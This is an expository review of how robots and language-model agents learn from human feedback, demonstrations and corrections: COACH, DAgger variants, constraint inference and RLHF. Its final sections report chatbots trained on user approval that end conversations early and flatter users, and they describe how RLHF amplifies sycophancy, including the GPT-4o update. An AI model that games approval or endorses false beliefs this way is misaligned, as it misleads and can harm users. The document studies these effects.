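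The evidence was weaker when people trained one dog over time. The researchers scripted a dog that improved over several days and then, near the end, walked the six-move loop. After two perfect days, 24 of 37 people still gave the loop a positive total. In a second version, after seven perfect days, the average total was no longer distinguishable from zero, though correct moves still earned praise. People apparently reduce their rewards once a learner knows the task, which neither theory predicts in its simple form. In a third set of experiments, participants trained real learning algorithms, some of which accumulated reward while others treated feedback as a signal. Across all three sets, Ho and colleagues found a strong bias towards using feedback to communicate.

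People also differed in what they communicated. In the first experiment, 15 of the 39 people praised correct moves and criticised incorrect ones. Another 16 praised any move onto the path, even one away from the house, and criticised any move into the garden. They were marking which moves were permitted rather than which were best. A robot learning house rules from such a teacher would be wrong to conclude that every praised move helps to deliver the tea, but it would have a good idea of where it may go.

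People seem to think of punishment in the same way. According to *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference*, people believe a harmless punishment that carries a clear message will work as well as a harmful one.

### Better or worse than usual

TAMER and policy shaping also assume that a teacher's verdict on an action doesn't depend on how well the agent usually does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with another virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. All participants watched the same third attempt, in which the dog avoided the green squares but took a roundabout route. In the first two attempts, one group had seen the dog walk straight through the green, another had seen the roundabout route, and the rest had seen the best route. On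 a scale from −50 to 50, the median response to the first step of the third attempt was 24 among people whose dog had improved, −23.5 among those whose dog had stayed the same, and −18 among those whose dog had got worse.

The researchers propose that feedback behaves like an *advantage*, the difference between the value of an action and the value of what the agent usually does:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

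Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the available actions, weighted by how often the policy chooses each one.

MacGlashan and colleagues show that when an agent has three actions, the second-best can earn praise early in training and criticism later. Suppose the robot can cross in front of the television (worth 0.30 after the residents' disapproval), go the long way round by the corridor (0.48), or detour behind the armchairs (0.64). Early on, it crosses in front of the television 90% of the time and takes each of the other routes 5% of the time, so the average value of its choices, V, is 0.326, and the corridor is better than average. Later, it goes behind the armchairs 90% of the time and takes each of the others 5% of the time, so V is 0.615, and the corridor is worse than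 average.

| Route | Value | Advantage early | Advantage late |
|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the television | 0.30 | −0.026 | −0.315 |
| By the corridor | 0.48 | +0.154 | −0.135 |
| Behind the armchairs | 0.64 | +0.314 | +0.025 |

Taking the corridor is an improvement at first, but it becomes a lapse once the robot has learned a better route. Praise for the best route fades almost to nothing as the robot adopts it, which fits the tapering that Ho and colleagues observed.

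The theory does not fit the dog experiment exactly. Repeating its usual route gives the dog an advantage of zero, yet people who saw it take the roundabout route three times clearly criticised it. They seem to have judged the dog partly against its own record and partly against what they wanted it to do. This matters for norms because a teacher who gave feedback based only on advantage would hardly object to the robot's habit of crossing in front of the television.

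MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm for this kind of feedback and named it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, one component chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how much better or worse each one turned out than expected. In COACH the person does the critic's job. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers that define the policy π, and f for the person's feedback, each update is

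Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make the action just taken more likely. Praise moves θ in that direction and criticism moves it in the opposite direction, in proportion to the strength of the feedback. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for frequent actions getting feedback more often. If the policy has one adjustable preference for each of two equally likely actions and α = 0.05, a single +1 raises the probability of the praised action from 0.50 to about 0.51. If the feedback equals the advantage, the updates on average increase expected reward until no small change to the policy would increase it further.

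COACH also avoids a failure that the researchers produced in TAMER. They trained a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward. TAMER treats each reward as a sample of how much approval to expect, so a positive reward that is smaller than expected lowers the estimate. If the estimates are 3 for staying and 2.5 for driving, a reward of 1 with α = 0.3 lowers the estimate for staying to 2.4, below the estimate for driving. In COACH, any positive feedback strengthens the action.

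MacGlashan and colleagues compared the algorithms using three simulated styles of teacher in a small grid world. Q-learning did well with rewards for the task itself but fell into loops when the teacher praised every correct move. With that teacher, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. When feedback equalled the advantage, COACH did best, while 29% of TAMER's runs never improved. As one would expect, each algorithm did best with the teacher it was designed for. TAMER may also have been at a disadvantage, because the update rule printed in their paper adds each piece of feedback to the estimate, whereas Knox and Stone's rule moves the estimate towards the feedback.

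On the wheeled robot, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, and TAMER learned the three simplest. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew which strategies COACH could use. Because the robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, COACH kept a fading record of recent actions and spread each reward over it. The record faded by half in about half a second for ordinary feedback, and in almost four minutes for a special reward of +4. The slower fading let the trainer use the ball to lead the robot to the cylinder and then reward the whole journey at once.

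### When the teacher's standard moves

COACH can handle changing feedback if the changes follow the agent's ability. *Pref-GUIDE* compares scores within short windows, a method that doesn't depend on why the scores change. A trainer might, for example, reward an agent for exploring at first and later mark it down for not heading to the goal. The data came from 50 people who each scored agents continuously for five minutes of a bowling game, ten minutes of a treasure hunt and ten minutes of hide-and-seek. One trainer gave sharply different scores to clips that looked nearly identical but were at least 100 time steps apart. Either a rising standard or a lapse of attention could produce this pattern, so it is better evidence that the scores were inconsistent than of why.

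Each window holds ten consecutive clips, which cover five seconds and yield 45 pairwise comparisons. Two clips tie if their scores differ by less than 5% of the scoring range. On a scale from −1 to 1, for example, 0.30 and 0.35 tie, while 0.55 beats 0.30. A reward model learns to give higher values to the preferred clips, and the agent keeps training with it for 15 to 50 minutes after the person has left.

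With feedback from the 15 trainers who scored highest on cognitive tests, agents trained this way beat those trained on *GUIDE*'s fitted scores in all three games. With feedback from all 50 trainers, they did slightly worse than *GUIDE* in the treasure hunt. *Pref-GUIDE* therefore adds a vote. Each trainer's reward model compares every pair of clips, and the share of votes becomes the label. Voting gave the best results with either group, and it beat rewards that experts wrote by hand in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. Removing either the short windows or the ties lowered performance.

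Voting worked because all 50 people wanted the same thing, so their disagreements were mostly noise. If half the residents want the robot to announce itself and half want it to keep quiet, averaging their votes produces a tie that matches neither group's preference. The short windows have a drawback too, since they discard any direct judgement that the robot behaves better now than it did ten minutes ago.

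### Checking the interpretation

A designer can measure how consistent a teacher is before relying on the feedback. For example, the designer can record a few dozen clips of the robot and have the carer judge each one twice, some minutes apart. If the carer makes independent errors and is right with probability C, the two verdicts agree with probability C² + (1 − C)². Agreement on 68% of the clips therefore implies C = 0.8, and policy shaping takes this estimate of C as an input. The clips should all show the same version of the robot, because a carer who believes it has improved may have good reason to judge it differently. This test cannot detect a carer who is consistently mistaken.

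A trainer's silence can also carry information. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) treat feedback as a message whose meaning depends on the trainer's strategy, partly because some trainers use a lack of feedback as a signal. For example, a carer might criticise 70% of wrong moves but praise only 10% of right ones, and never praise a wrong move or criticise a right one. This carer stays silent after 30% of wrong moves and 90% of right ones, so if right and wrong moves are equally common, a move met with silence has a 75% chance of being right. If a carer with the opposite habits praises 70% of right moves and criticises 10% of wrong ones, a move met with silence has a 75% chance of being wrong. A robot can estimate these rates from moves it already knows to be right or wrong, but it also needs to know whether the carer is watching, because silence from a carer who has left the room says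 nothing about the move.

The teacher needs to know what the robot has learned, especially if they judge it against its usual behaviour. People are good at estimating a learner's level. In Ho and colleagues' experiment with a single improving dog, ratings of its ability correlated at 0.95 with its actual ability. Ratings of its daily improvement correlated at only 0.44 in the 2019 analysis, although Ho and colleagues had put that figure at 0.85 in 2015. A learner can help by making its state visible, as the cook did with its glances. Thomaz and colleagues also planned to have the cook undo its last action after criticism where it could, so that the teacher would see at once that it had received the criticism. The care-home robot could say, "I'll go behind the armchairs while the television is on." If the carer had actually objected to the noise of its wheels, they could correct it before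 it spent a week taking detours.

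## Teaching by demonstration and correction

The carer can take hold of the robot's arm and pour the tea with it instead of pressing buttons. The demonstration contains the action, so the robot doesn't have to guess which action a press referred to. It still has to work out what the carer was trying to achieve and what to do in situations the carer never showed it.

### Why a copied policy goes wrong

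*Behaviour cloning* is the simplest way to learn from demonstrations. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) describes it as supervised learning on recordings that an expert made beforehand. The policy learns to predict the expert's action from the expert's situation, without rewards or trial and error.

Copying the carer can fail because the robot's own actions determine what it sees next. Suppose it drifts ten centimetres to the left on its way to Ruth. The carer never drifted, so no recording covers an approach from there. The robot has to guess, and a bad guess takes it somewhere even less familiar.

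Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, limit how much worse the copy can perform than the expert on average. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the copy has a probability ε of choosing a different action from the expert in the situations the expert visited. The copy's expected total penalty then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, because the copy is expected to make about Tε mistakes and each can affect up to T steps.

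With a 1% chance of a slip at each step (ε = 0.01) and 100 steps (T = 100), the limit is 100 wrong steps. That is every step in the task, so the limit guarantees nothing. The actual number may be lower. If the robot never recovers from a slip, it has a 63% chance of slipping at some point and gets 37 steps wrong on average. If it always recovers at once, it gets one step wrong on average.

More demonstrations may not help. Ross and colleagues trained an agent to imitate a person steering a kart around a floating track in a racing game, and the agent kept falling off however many laps it learned from. The laps were much alike, so they seldom showed how to recover from a mistake. In a Super Mario game, an agent trained to imitate a planning program often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the agent had no example of what to do when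 it was already up against one.

### Labelling the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is *DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects teaching in the situations that the learner gets itself into:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the learner trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The learner attempts the task with that policy.
3. The expert labels each state the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
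4. The learner adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. The learner repeats steps 2 to 4, and the designer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

When the robot drifts left, the carer labels that position "turn right", and the next policy is trained on that example. In the racing game, each round used one lap of about 1,000 labelled images. The kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never did after fifteen.

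DAgger limits the extra cost to uTε plus a constant, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

| | Behaviour cloning | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on extra cost | T²ε | uTε, plus a constant |
| ε = 0.01, u = 1, T = 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| ε = 0.01, u = 1, T = 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Situations in which ε applies | Those the expert visited | Those the successive learners visited |

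The comparison of 100 with 1 depends on several assumptions. The expert must be able to recover from the learner's mistakes. If one error can ruin the rest of the task, as spilling the tea would, u grows with T and DAgger's advantage disappears. The proof also needs a learning method whose average performance approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues get this from a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally lack. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT, so a task of 100 steps needs a lot of labelling. The table also uses the same ε for both methods, but DAgger's may be larger because its policy has to match the expert across all the odd positions that earlier learners reached.

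### Taking over only when needed

Labelling is also awkward for people. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out that people steer by watching the effect of their steering, which they can't see when they only label. Some versions of DAgger switch control between the person and the agent at random, which can feel like a lag in the controls and lead people to overcorrect.

In Kelly and colleagues' *human-gated* version of DAgger, the robot acts until the person judges that it is no longer safe. The person then takes over, brings it back to safety and returns control. The method adds only the person's actions during these takeovers to the training data. They tested it on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The cloned policy collided once and left the road six times, while the DAgger policy collided once and left the road once. The human-gated policy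 did neither, although the researchers warn that they had too little data from the car for statistical confidence.

If the robot needs help for 10 of its 100 steps, the person takes over and supplies 10 actions instead of 100 labels. *DeMaVLA* (2026), which uses takeovers to teach a robot to fold clothes, notes that takeovers become rarer as the policy improves, so their frequency shows whether more teaching is worthwhile. But someone still has to watch all 100 steps and react quickly.

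In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) have the robot ask for help instead. A separate model estimates from camera images how much of the task is complete. The robot calls a person when the estimate falls sharply, which can happen if the robot drops an object, or when it stops rising, which can happen if the robot keeps missing a grasp. They tested a robot arm on four tasks, running each version of the policy 20 times, so each run counts for five percentage points. After two rounds of corrections, success rose from 65% to 80% at stacking blocks, from 20% to 40% at putting a marker in a cup, from 35% to 45% at moving bread from a toaster to a bowl, and from 75% to 90% at emptying a basket. One rival method did better on the bread, at 50%, and another tied on the marker.

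This way of asking for help would miss most norm violations. A robot that crosses in front of the television is still making progress towards Ruth, so it would never ask for help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) instead trains a model of the person's decisions to intervene. With such a model, the robot could in principle learn to stop before it reaches the television, provided that someone had intervened there before.

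### What makes a good correction

What the person does during a takeover also matters. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, asked operators of a two-armed robot to move it back to a familiar position and then complete the step that had gone wrong, after which the attempt ended. The robot learned to back up and try again. Ordinary recordings rarely teach this. In a sample from DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, under 4% of the episodes contained a recovery. If a robot can always get back to the start and each attempt works half the time, it will succeed within three attempts 87.5% of the time.

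With five hours of data, including the takeovers, the robot hung up a shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. Another laboratory had reached 75.0% on a similar task with about 89 hours of demonstrations. The robots and set-ups differed, so a comparison on the same robot is fairer. On Hu and colleagues' own robot, their method needed at most half as much data as full demonstrations. Retrying helps less with norms, however, because a robot that has blocked the view of a television blocks it again when it backs away.

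Taking over completely can itself produce poor examples, because the person has to steer an unfamiliar machine from an awkward position. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, therefore mixed the two sets of commands during a correction:

executed action = (1 − α) × person's action + α × robot's action

The person gets more control (a lower α) when they push harder, when they disagree with the robot, or when the robot is in an unfamiliar situation. The robot then trains on the mixed action. The researchers tested this on two tasks, putting a can away in a cupboard and scooping almonds into a bag. Each task used 45 initial demonstrations, then five rounds of 15 attempts with corrections. Over 20 test runs, mixed control produced 70% success with the cupboard and 50% with the almonds, compared with 40% and 15% for ordinary takeovers.

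Experienced demonstrators made those corrections. When 14 novices made them instead, both methods produced smaller gains, and ordinary takeovers reduced success at scooping almonds to 0%. Mixed control still improved the robot and let the novices finish sooner, but the study found no clear difference in how demanding they considered the two methods. Care-home staff will probably be more like the novices than the experienced demonstrators.

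### Inferring the goal

These methods all copy actions, whereas *inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would make the demonstrated actions sensible, then trains a policy to pursue it. A robot that has learned the goal can make tea in a kitchen laid out differently from the one in the recordings.

Unfortunately, many goals can explain the same behaviour. Suppose that in ten recordings a carer makes Ruth's tea, and each time reaches past the white mugs at the front of the cupboard to take a blue one from the back. The longer reach takes two extra moves, at 0.04 each. Three possible goals make the blue mug worth the trouble:

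- Ruth likes the blue mug, so giving it to her earns an extra 0.2.
- The white mugs belong to other residents, so using one for anybody else costs 0.2.
- The blue mug has the best handle, so giving it to anyone earns an extra 0.2.

The blue mug comes out ahead by 0.2 − 0.08 = 0.12 under each goal, so ten more recordings of the same scene would not help tell the goals apart. They give different results only when something changes, for instance when somebody donates a green mug and the staff keep it at the back.

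| Goal | Blue mug is dirty | Tea for a visitor, all mugs clean |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth likes the blue mug | White | White |
| White mugs belong to other residents | Green | Blue or green |
| The blue mug has the best handle | White | Blue |

Only the rule about other people's mugs is a norm, and a robot that learns either of the other goals will break it as soon as the blue mug goes into the dishwasher. The recordings also fit less plausible goals. If no outcome were rewarded or penalized, for example, every choice would be equally good. An algorithm therefore needs a further assumption to choose between goals, and the robot needs to see varied situations or ask.

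### Inferring what people avoid

Sometimes the robot already knows the goal and needs to learn only the restrictions on pursuing it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines that field as using experts' demonstrations to infer the implicit constraints they respect. One method, from *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), chooses the constraints that make the demonstrations most likely.

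This requires a model of how people choose. The maximum-entropy model supposes that people usually take better options but not always, so that the probability of a route with reward R is

P(route) = exp(κR) / Σ exp(κR′)

The sum runs over the rewards R′ of all the permitted routes, and κ sets how reliably people choose the best one. With κ = 10 and the task rewards for the three routes to Ruth, the model gives these probabilities:

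| Route | Task reward | Probability if everything is allowed | Probability if crossing is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the television | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Behind the armchairs | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| By the corridor | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

On each trip, a carer is about five times as likely to go behind the armchairs if crossing is forbidden as if it is allowed. Five trips behind the armchairs favour the ban by about 3,500 to 1. Prohibitions are hard to learn by observation because people who obey them do nothing an observer could notice. Seeing someone pass up an obvious shortcut partly solves this problem, because it is evidence of a ban.

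But nobody used the corridor either. Banning the corridor as well raises the probability of the armchair route from 0.83 to 1, so five trips favour this second ban by about 2.5 to 1. A method that only maximised likelihood would forbid everything that nobody did, so the designer has to decide how large a gain in likelihood justifies a ban. Not doing something is good evidence of a ban only if the demonstrator would otherwise probably have done it. Most things that people don't do in a living room are like the corridor, because people would have little reason to do them even if they were allowed.

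Even the 3,500 to 1 figure is unreliable, because it is calculated as if the trips were independent, when they may all reflect one carer's habit. It also depends on the robot knowing everything the carer wanted. If the carer goes behind the armchairs to check on a resident who sits there, the detour is not evidence of a ban. And if the carer is avoiding a loose cable, the robot will keep taking the detour after the cable is gone.

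### Copying a new demonstrator on the spot

The methods so far have to retrain the policy or infer a new goal for each new lesson. In the Google DeepMind study *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) trained an agent that, after training, can learn from a demonstrator it has just met without changing its network's weights. The agent moves through a simulated landscape with coloured spheres, earning 1 point for each sphere it enters in the right order and losing 1 for each it enters out of order. The landscape and the order are new in every episode, so the agent can't memorise a solution during training.

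The agent was trained by reinforcement learning alongside a scripted expert that knew the order. Its network needed a memory, and it needed to predict the expert's position, which made it pay attention to the expert. The expert also had to disappear and return at random, so that an agent that merely followed it received no reward during the gaps. To learn in complicated landscapes, the agent also needed training that became harder as it improved.

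To separate following from remembering, the researchers compared the agent's score with the expert present throughout (A_full), present for the first half (A_half) and absent (A_solo), relative to the expert's own score E:

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing scores E, ½E and 0 in those conditions, so its CT is 0.75. An agent that also remembers perfectly gets 1, and an agent that ignores the expert gets 0. In the simplest landscape, the agent first learned to follow, and its CT reached about 0.75. It then learned to remember, and CT approached 1. Eventually it learned to find the order by experiment, and CT fell back towards 0.

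The version trained in varied landscapes kept performing well for several periods of 900 steps after the expert left, although its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps. It could also learn from recorded human movements. Every task could be solved equally well in a particular order or its reverse, and in 1,000 trials the agent always used the order it had seen.

The agent copied mistakes just as readily. When the expert demonstrated a wrong order and left, the agent kept repeating that order despite losing reward. Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute this to training with near-perfect experts, and suggest adding unreliable experts and experts with different aims to the training. In an earlier version of the work, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the expert switched from a right order to a wrong one halfway through, and the agent kept following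 the expert.

An agent like this could learn a new custom from a single demonstration, which would be valuable in a group whose norms change, but it would also learn a demonstrator's mistake the same way. The order of spheres that earned a reward never changed during an episode, so the experiments did not test whether the agent could tell a changed rule from an error. The human recordings also came from one member of the research team, and visiting spheres is very different from living with people.

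### Common, permitted and out of date

Demonstrations show what people do, but not whether they are acting from habit or following a norm. Carers may also have permissions that the robot lacks. They open Ruth's wardrobe to fetch her cardigan, and a robot that copies them learns to do the same without having permission. The recordings may also leave out behaviour that everyone would allow, such as crossing in front of the television to help a resident who has fallen.

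When a person takes control from a robot, this comes closer to showing what the robot is permitted to do. Kelly and colleagues call the states in which the person leaves the robot in control the "permitted set". They used "permitted" to mean safe on the road, but in a living room a carer may take over because the robot is about to spill something, is slow, or is being rude. Identifying the reason requires evidence from people's reactions as well as their actions.

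Old recordings also cause problems when norms change. Suppose the robot has 900 recordings of carers serving the longest-standing residents first. The residents then agree that whoever sits down first should be served first, and the carers add 100 recordings of the new order. DAgger trains on everything it has collected, so where the two orders conflict, old examples outnumber new ones nine to one, and the robot keeps serving the longest-standing residents first.

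Giving recent corrections more weight helps the robot adapt. In their simulations, Li and colleagues drew 70% of the training examples from takeovers and 30% from the original demonstrations. They did this to improve performance, not to track change. With those proportions, examples of the new serving order would outnumber examples of the old one by seven to three if all the takeovers came after the change. But takeovers also accumulate, and after the next change most of them will be out of date. The designer could delete the old recordings, but they are also the robot's main examples of how to carry a cup without spilling it.

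## Teaching language-model agents through ratings and conversation

The carers could also tell the robot that whoever sits down first now gets tea first. For this it needs a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can use this ability to hold a conversation or choose an action. A language-model agent can follow an instruction as soon as it reads it. Making it behave well without a reminder each time takes further training, for which developers rely heavily on people's judgements of its replies.

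### From comparisons to a policy

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the agent then trains by reinforcement learning to earn a high predicted reward. A 2012 method had already used human comparisons of stretches of behaviour, but it relied on being able to reset the system to any state. The 2017 method removed that requirement and used deep neural networks, and today's training on comparisons descends from it. Zhang and colleagues note that people had to judge as little as 1% of the agent's actions.

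The usual link between choices and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two behaviours, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

When two behaviors have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if the first behavior's reward is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible. Suppose raters compare a robot that announces itself when it enters a room with one that enters quietly, and 60% prefer the announcement. The best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

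A robot that copied the raters' proportions would announce itself 60% of the time, but training doesn't aim for that. It maximises reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the known solution to this problem:

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β sets how strongly training favors higher reward. If the original robot was equally likely to announce itself or keep quiet, a gap of 0.41 has the following effect.

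| β | Chance that the trained robot announces itself |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |
| 20 | over 99.9% |

A common shortcut, *best-of-N*, samples N replies and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. With four samples, the robot keeps quiet only if all four replies are quiet, which happens 1 time in 16. The size of the gap in predicted reward doesn't matter, so a gap of 0.01 would override the minority's preference just as often as a larger one.

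As with the votes in *Pref-GUIDE*, that is the right result if the minority's choices were mistakes, but not if 40 of every 100 residents really want quiet. The comparisons look the same in both cases. Companies face this problem on a much larger scale. OpenAI acknowledges in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that no single default personality can suit 500 million weekly users.

Fitting a reward to comparisons is still standard in 2026, though developers now have several variants. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. Some methods use another language model as the rater. For mathematics and code, a proof checker or tests can supply the reward. Companies also combine reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written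 rules of behaviour, and whether users like the answers.

### Learning from the people who use the agent

An agent's users give it unpaid feedback when they press thumbs up or thumbs down, write back, or edit what it wrote. An edit corrects the agent's draft and also provides a comparison between the original and the version the user preferred. Ratings are scarcer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot attached a heart to only about one reply in a thousand.

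Follow-up messages are far more common than ratings and contain more detail. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a model to produce replies that would draw a given comment, then prompts it for replies that would draw praise. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) uses people's comments together with their long-term conversation history. Its experiments used a fixed set of conversations, but the paper argues that a deployed model would gain much more if it kept learning from its own conversations.

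An agent can store such a lesson in its network's weights or as a written note in external memory. *ReLiveGym* (2026), a test of agents that work for weeks at a time, includes an agent that uses notes. After each simulated day, a process records the agent's commitments, how things turned out, and figures such as the number of false alarms. The agent reads these notes the next day, and its weights don't change.

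| | Changing the weights | Writing a note |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | From minutes to days of training | Available as soon as the agent can read it |
| Undoing a mistake | Restore an earlier version, which loses later lessons too, or train against the mistake | Edit or delete the note |
| Side effects | Can change skills that the lesson had nothing to do with | Limited to occasions when the agent reads the note, though a bad note can tilt many replies |

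Training time varies greatly with model size. Han and colleagues trained a version of a large model in one to two days on 256 high-end chips. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) retrained a very small model each night, typically in about two minutes on a single chip.

Kongsilp's experiments also show that training an agent on correct examples can have side effects. A small customer-service agent practised airline and retail tasks for 30 days and trained only on conversations that had truly succeeded. About three quarters of these concerned airlines, because the agent succeeded there more often. Its success rate rose from 28% to 35% on airline tests, but fell from 11% to 6% on retail and from 32% to 10% on telephone support, which it never practised. Each figure is an average of three runs, and changes under about ten points may be noise, so only the loss in telephone support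 is clear. Balancing the practice examples might prevent that loss, but Kongsilp did not test this.

Notes avoid that kind of damage, but they can still do harm. OpenAI reports that a chatbot's memory of its user sometimes makes flattery worse. A note about a house rule also goes out of date when the rule changes, unless something tracks the change.

### Learning from 14,000 real conversations

Language models often get an answer right once somebody has complained about it, but the improvement lasts only as long as the conversation. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train the model to reply in the first place as it would have replied had it known what the user would say next. Their method works as follows:

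1. Take the conversation so far (x), the model's reply (y) and the user's next message (o).
2. Show the model x again, this time with o added as a future message that should guide its answer.
3. For each token of the original reply (a word or piece of a word), compare its probability with and without o.
4. Make tokens more likely if o raised their probability, and less likely if o lowered it.

The learning signal for token i is

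Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens) ]

Suppose the model drafts a letter to Ruth's doctor that begins "Hey", and the carer replies, "More formal, please." If the probability of "Hey" was 0.20 before this message was added to the model's input and is 0.02 afterwards, the signal for that word is log(0.1), or −2.3. A date in the letter might go from 0.90 to 0.91, for a signal close to zero. A thumbs down would have counted against the whole letter. The method needs no reward model or rater, but it depends on the model interpreting the complaint correctly.

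Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 14,000 real conversations from WildFeedback, which yielded some 50,000 replies with a follow-up message. WildFeedback consists of conversations selected from the much larger WildChat collection for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for revision. They also trained one model, Qwen3-8B, on a random sample of the same size from WildChat. The results for the two Qwen models were as follows.

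| Test | Qwen3-8B: before | Selected conversations | Random conversations | Qwen3-4B: before | Selected conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General quality of answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| Hard mathematics and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
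| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

Most of the gains are modest, and the smaller model's large gain came with a loss in mathematics and coding. The two other models, from the Olmo3 family, improved slightly. More importantly, the messy conversations did no serious damage, whereas training Qwen3-4B simply to imitate the logged replies halved its AlpacaEval score to 18.9. Older models had written those replies, and more than half of the conversations contained some dissatisfaction with them.

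The researchers then tested whether a model could adapt to one person. A simulated user wanted short, casual summaries suitable for beginners. A judge preferred the adapted model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% after 200. When the user's preference flipped after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed what it had learned. In another test, a model learned three compatible preferences one after another, with 500 interactions each, and kept the earlier ones.

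These results are promising for an agent that has to keep up with change, but the same language model played the user and judged the summaries. A simulated user with a fixed profile is also probably more consistent than Ruth. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that their method can't distinguish well-meant messages from malicious ones, so a user who keeps pushing for evasive or unsafe replies also trains the agent to give them.

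### When the agent learns to please

Han and colleagues measured what happens when a company trains a chatbot to earn approval. They fitted a reward model to a million replies, a tenth of which had received a heart, to predict how likely a reply was to get one. Across ten existing versions of the chatbot, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users gave, but none of those versions had been trained to earn hearts.

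The researchers then trained three versions, changing only the weight on predicted hearts and keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed. They randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
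| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts began saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished chatting. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The 28% gain in hearts was small in absolute terms, from about 100 per 100,000 replies to 128.

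This is *over-optimisation*, which happens when training pushes a stand-in for quality so hard that the stand-in stops tracking quality. The reward model correctly predicted that the new replies would earn more hearts, but a heart no longer meant that a reply was helpful. The helpfulness score also came from a reward model, fitted to expert raters' comparisons, so the 16% fall is only an estimate of what users lost.

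Flattery, which researchers call *sycophancy*, can arise in the same way. Shapira and colleagues define it as endorsing a user's false belief. They prove that training increases it when agreement is correlated with high reward among the original model's replies. Suppose the original model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and raters' existing bias toward agreement adds 0.41 to the reward for every agreeing reply. At β = 10, training amplifies that bias so much that the model agrees 96% of the time.

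In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished the release on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night, it responded to the problem by changing the model's standing written instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

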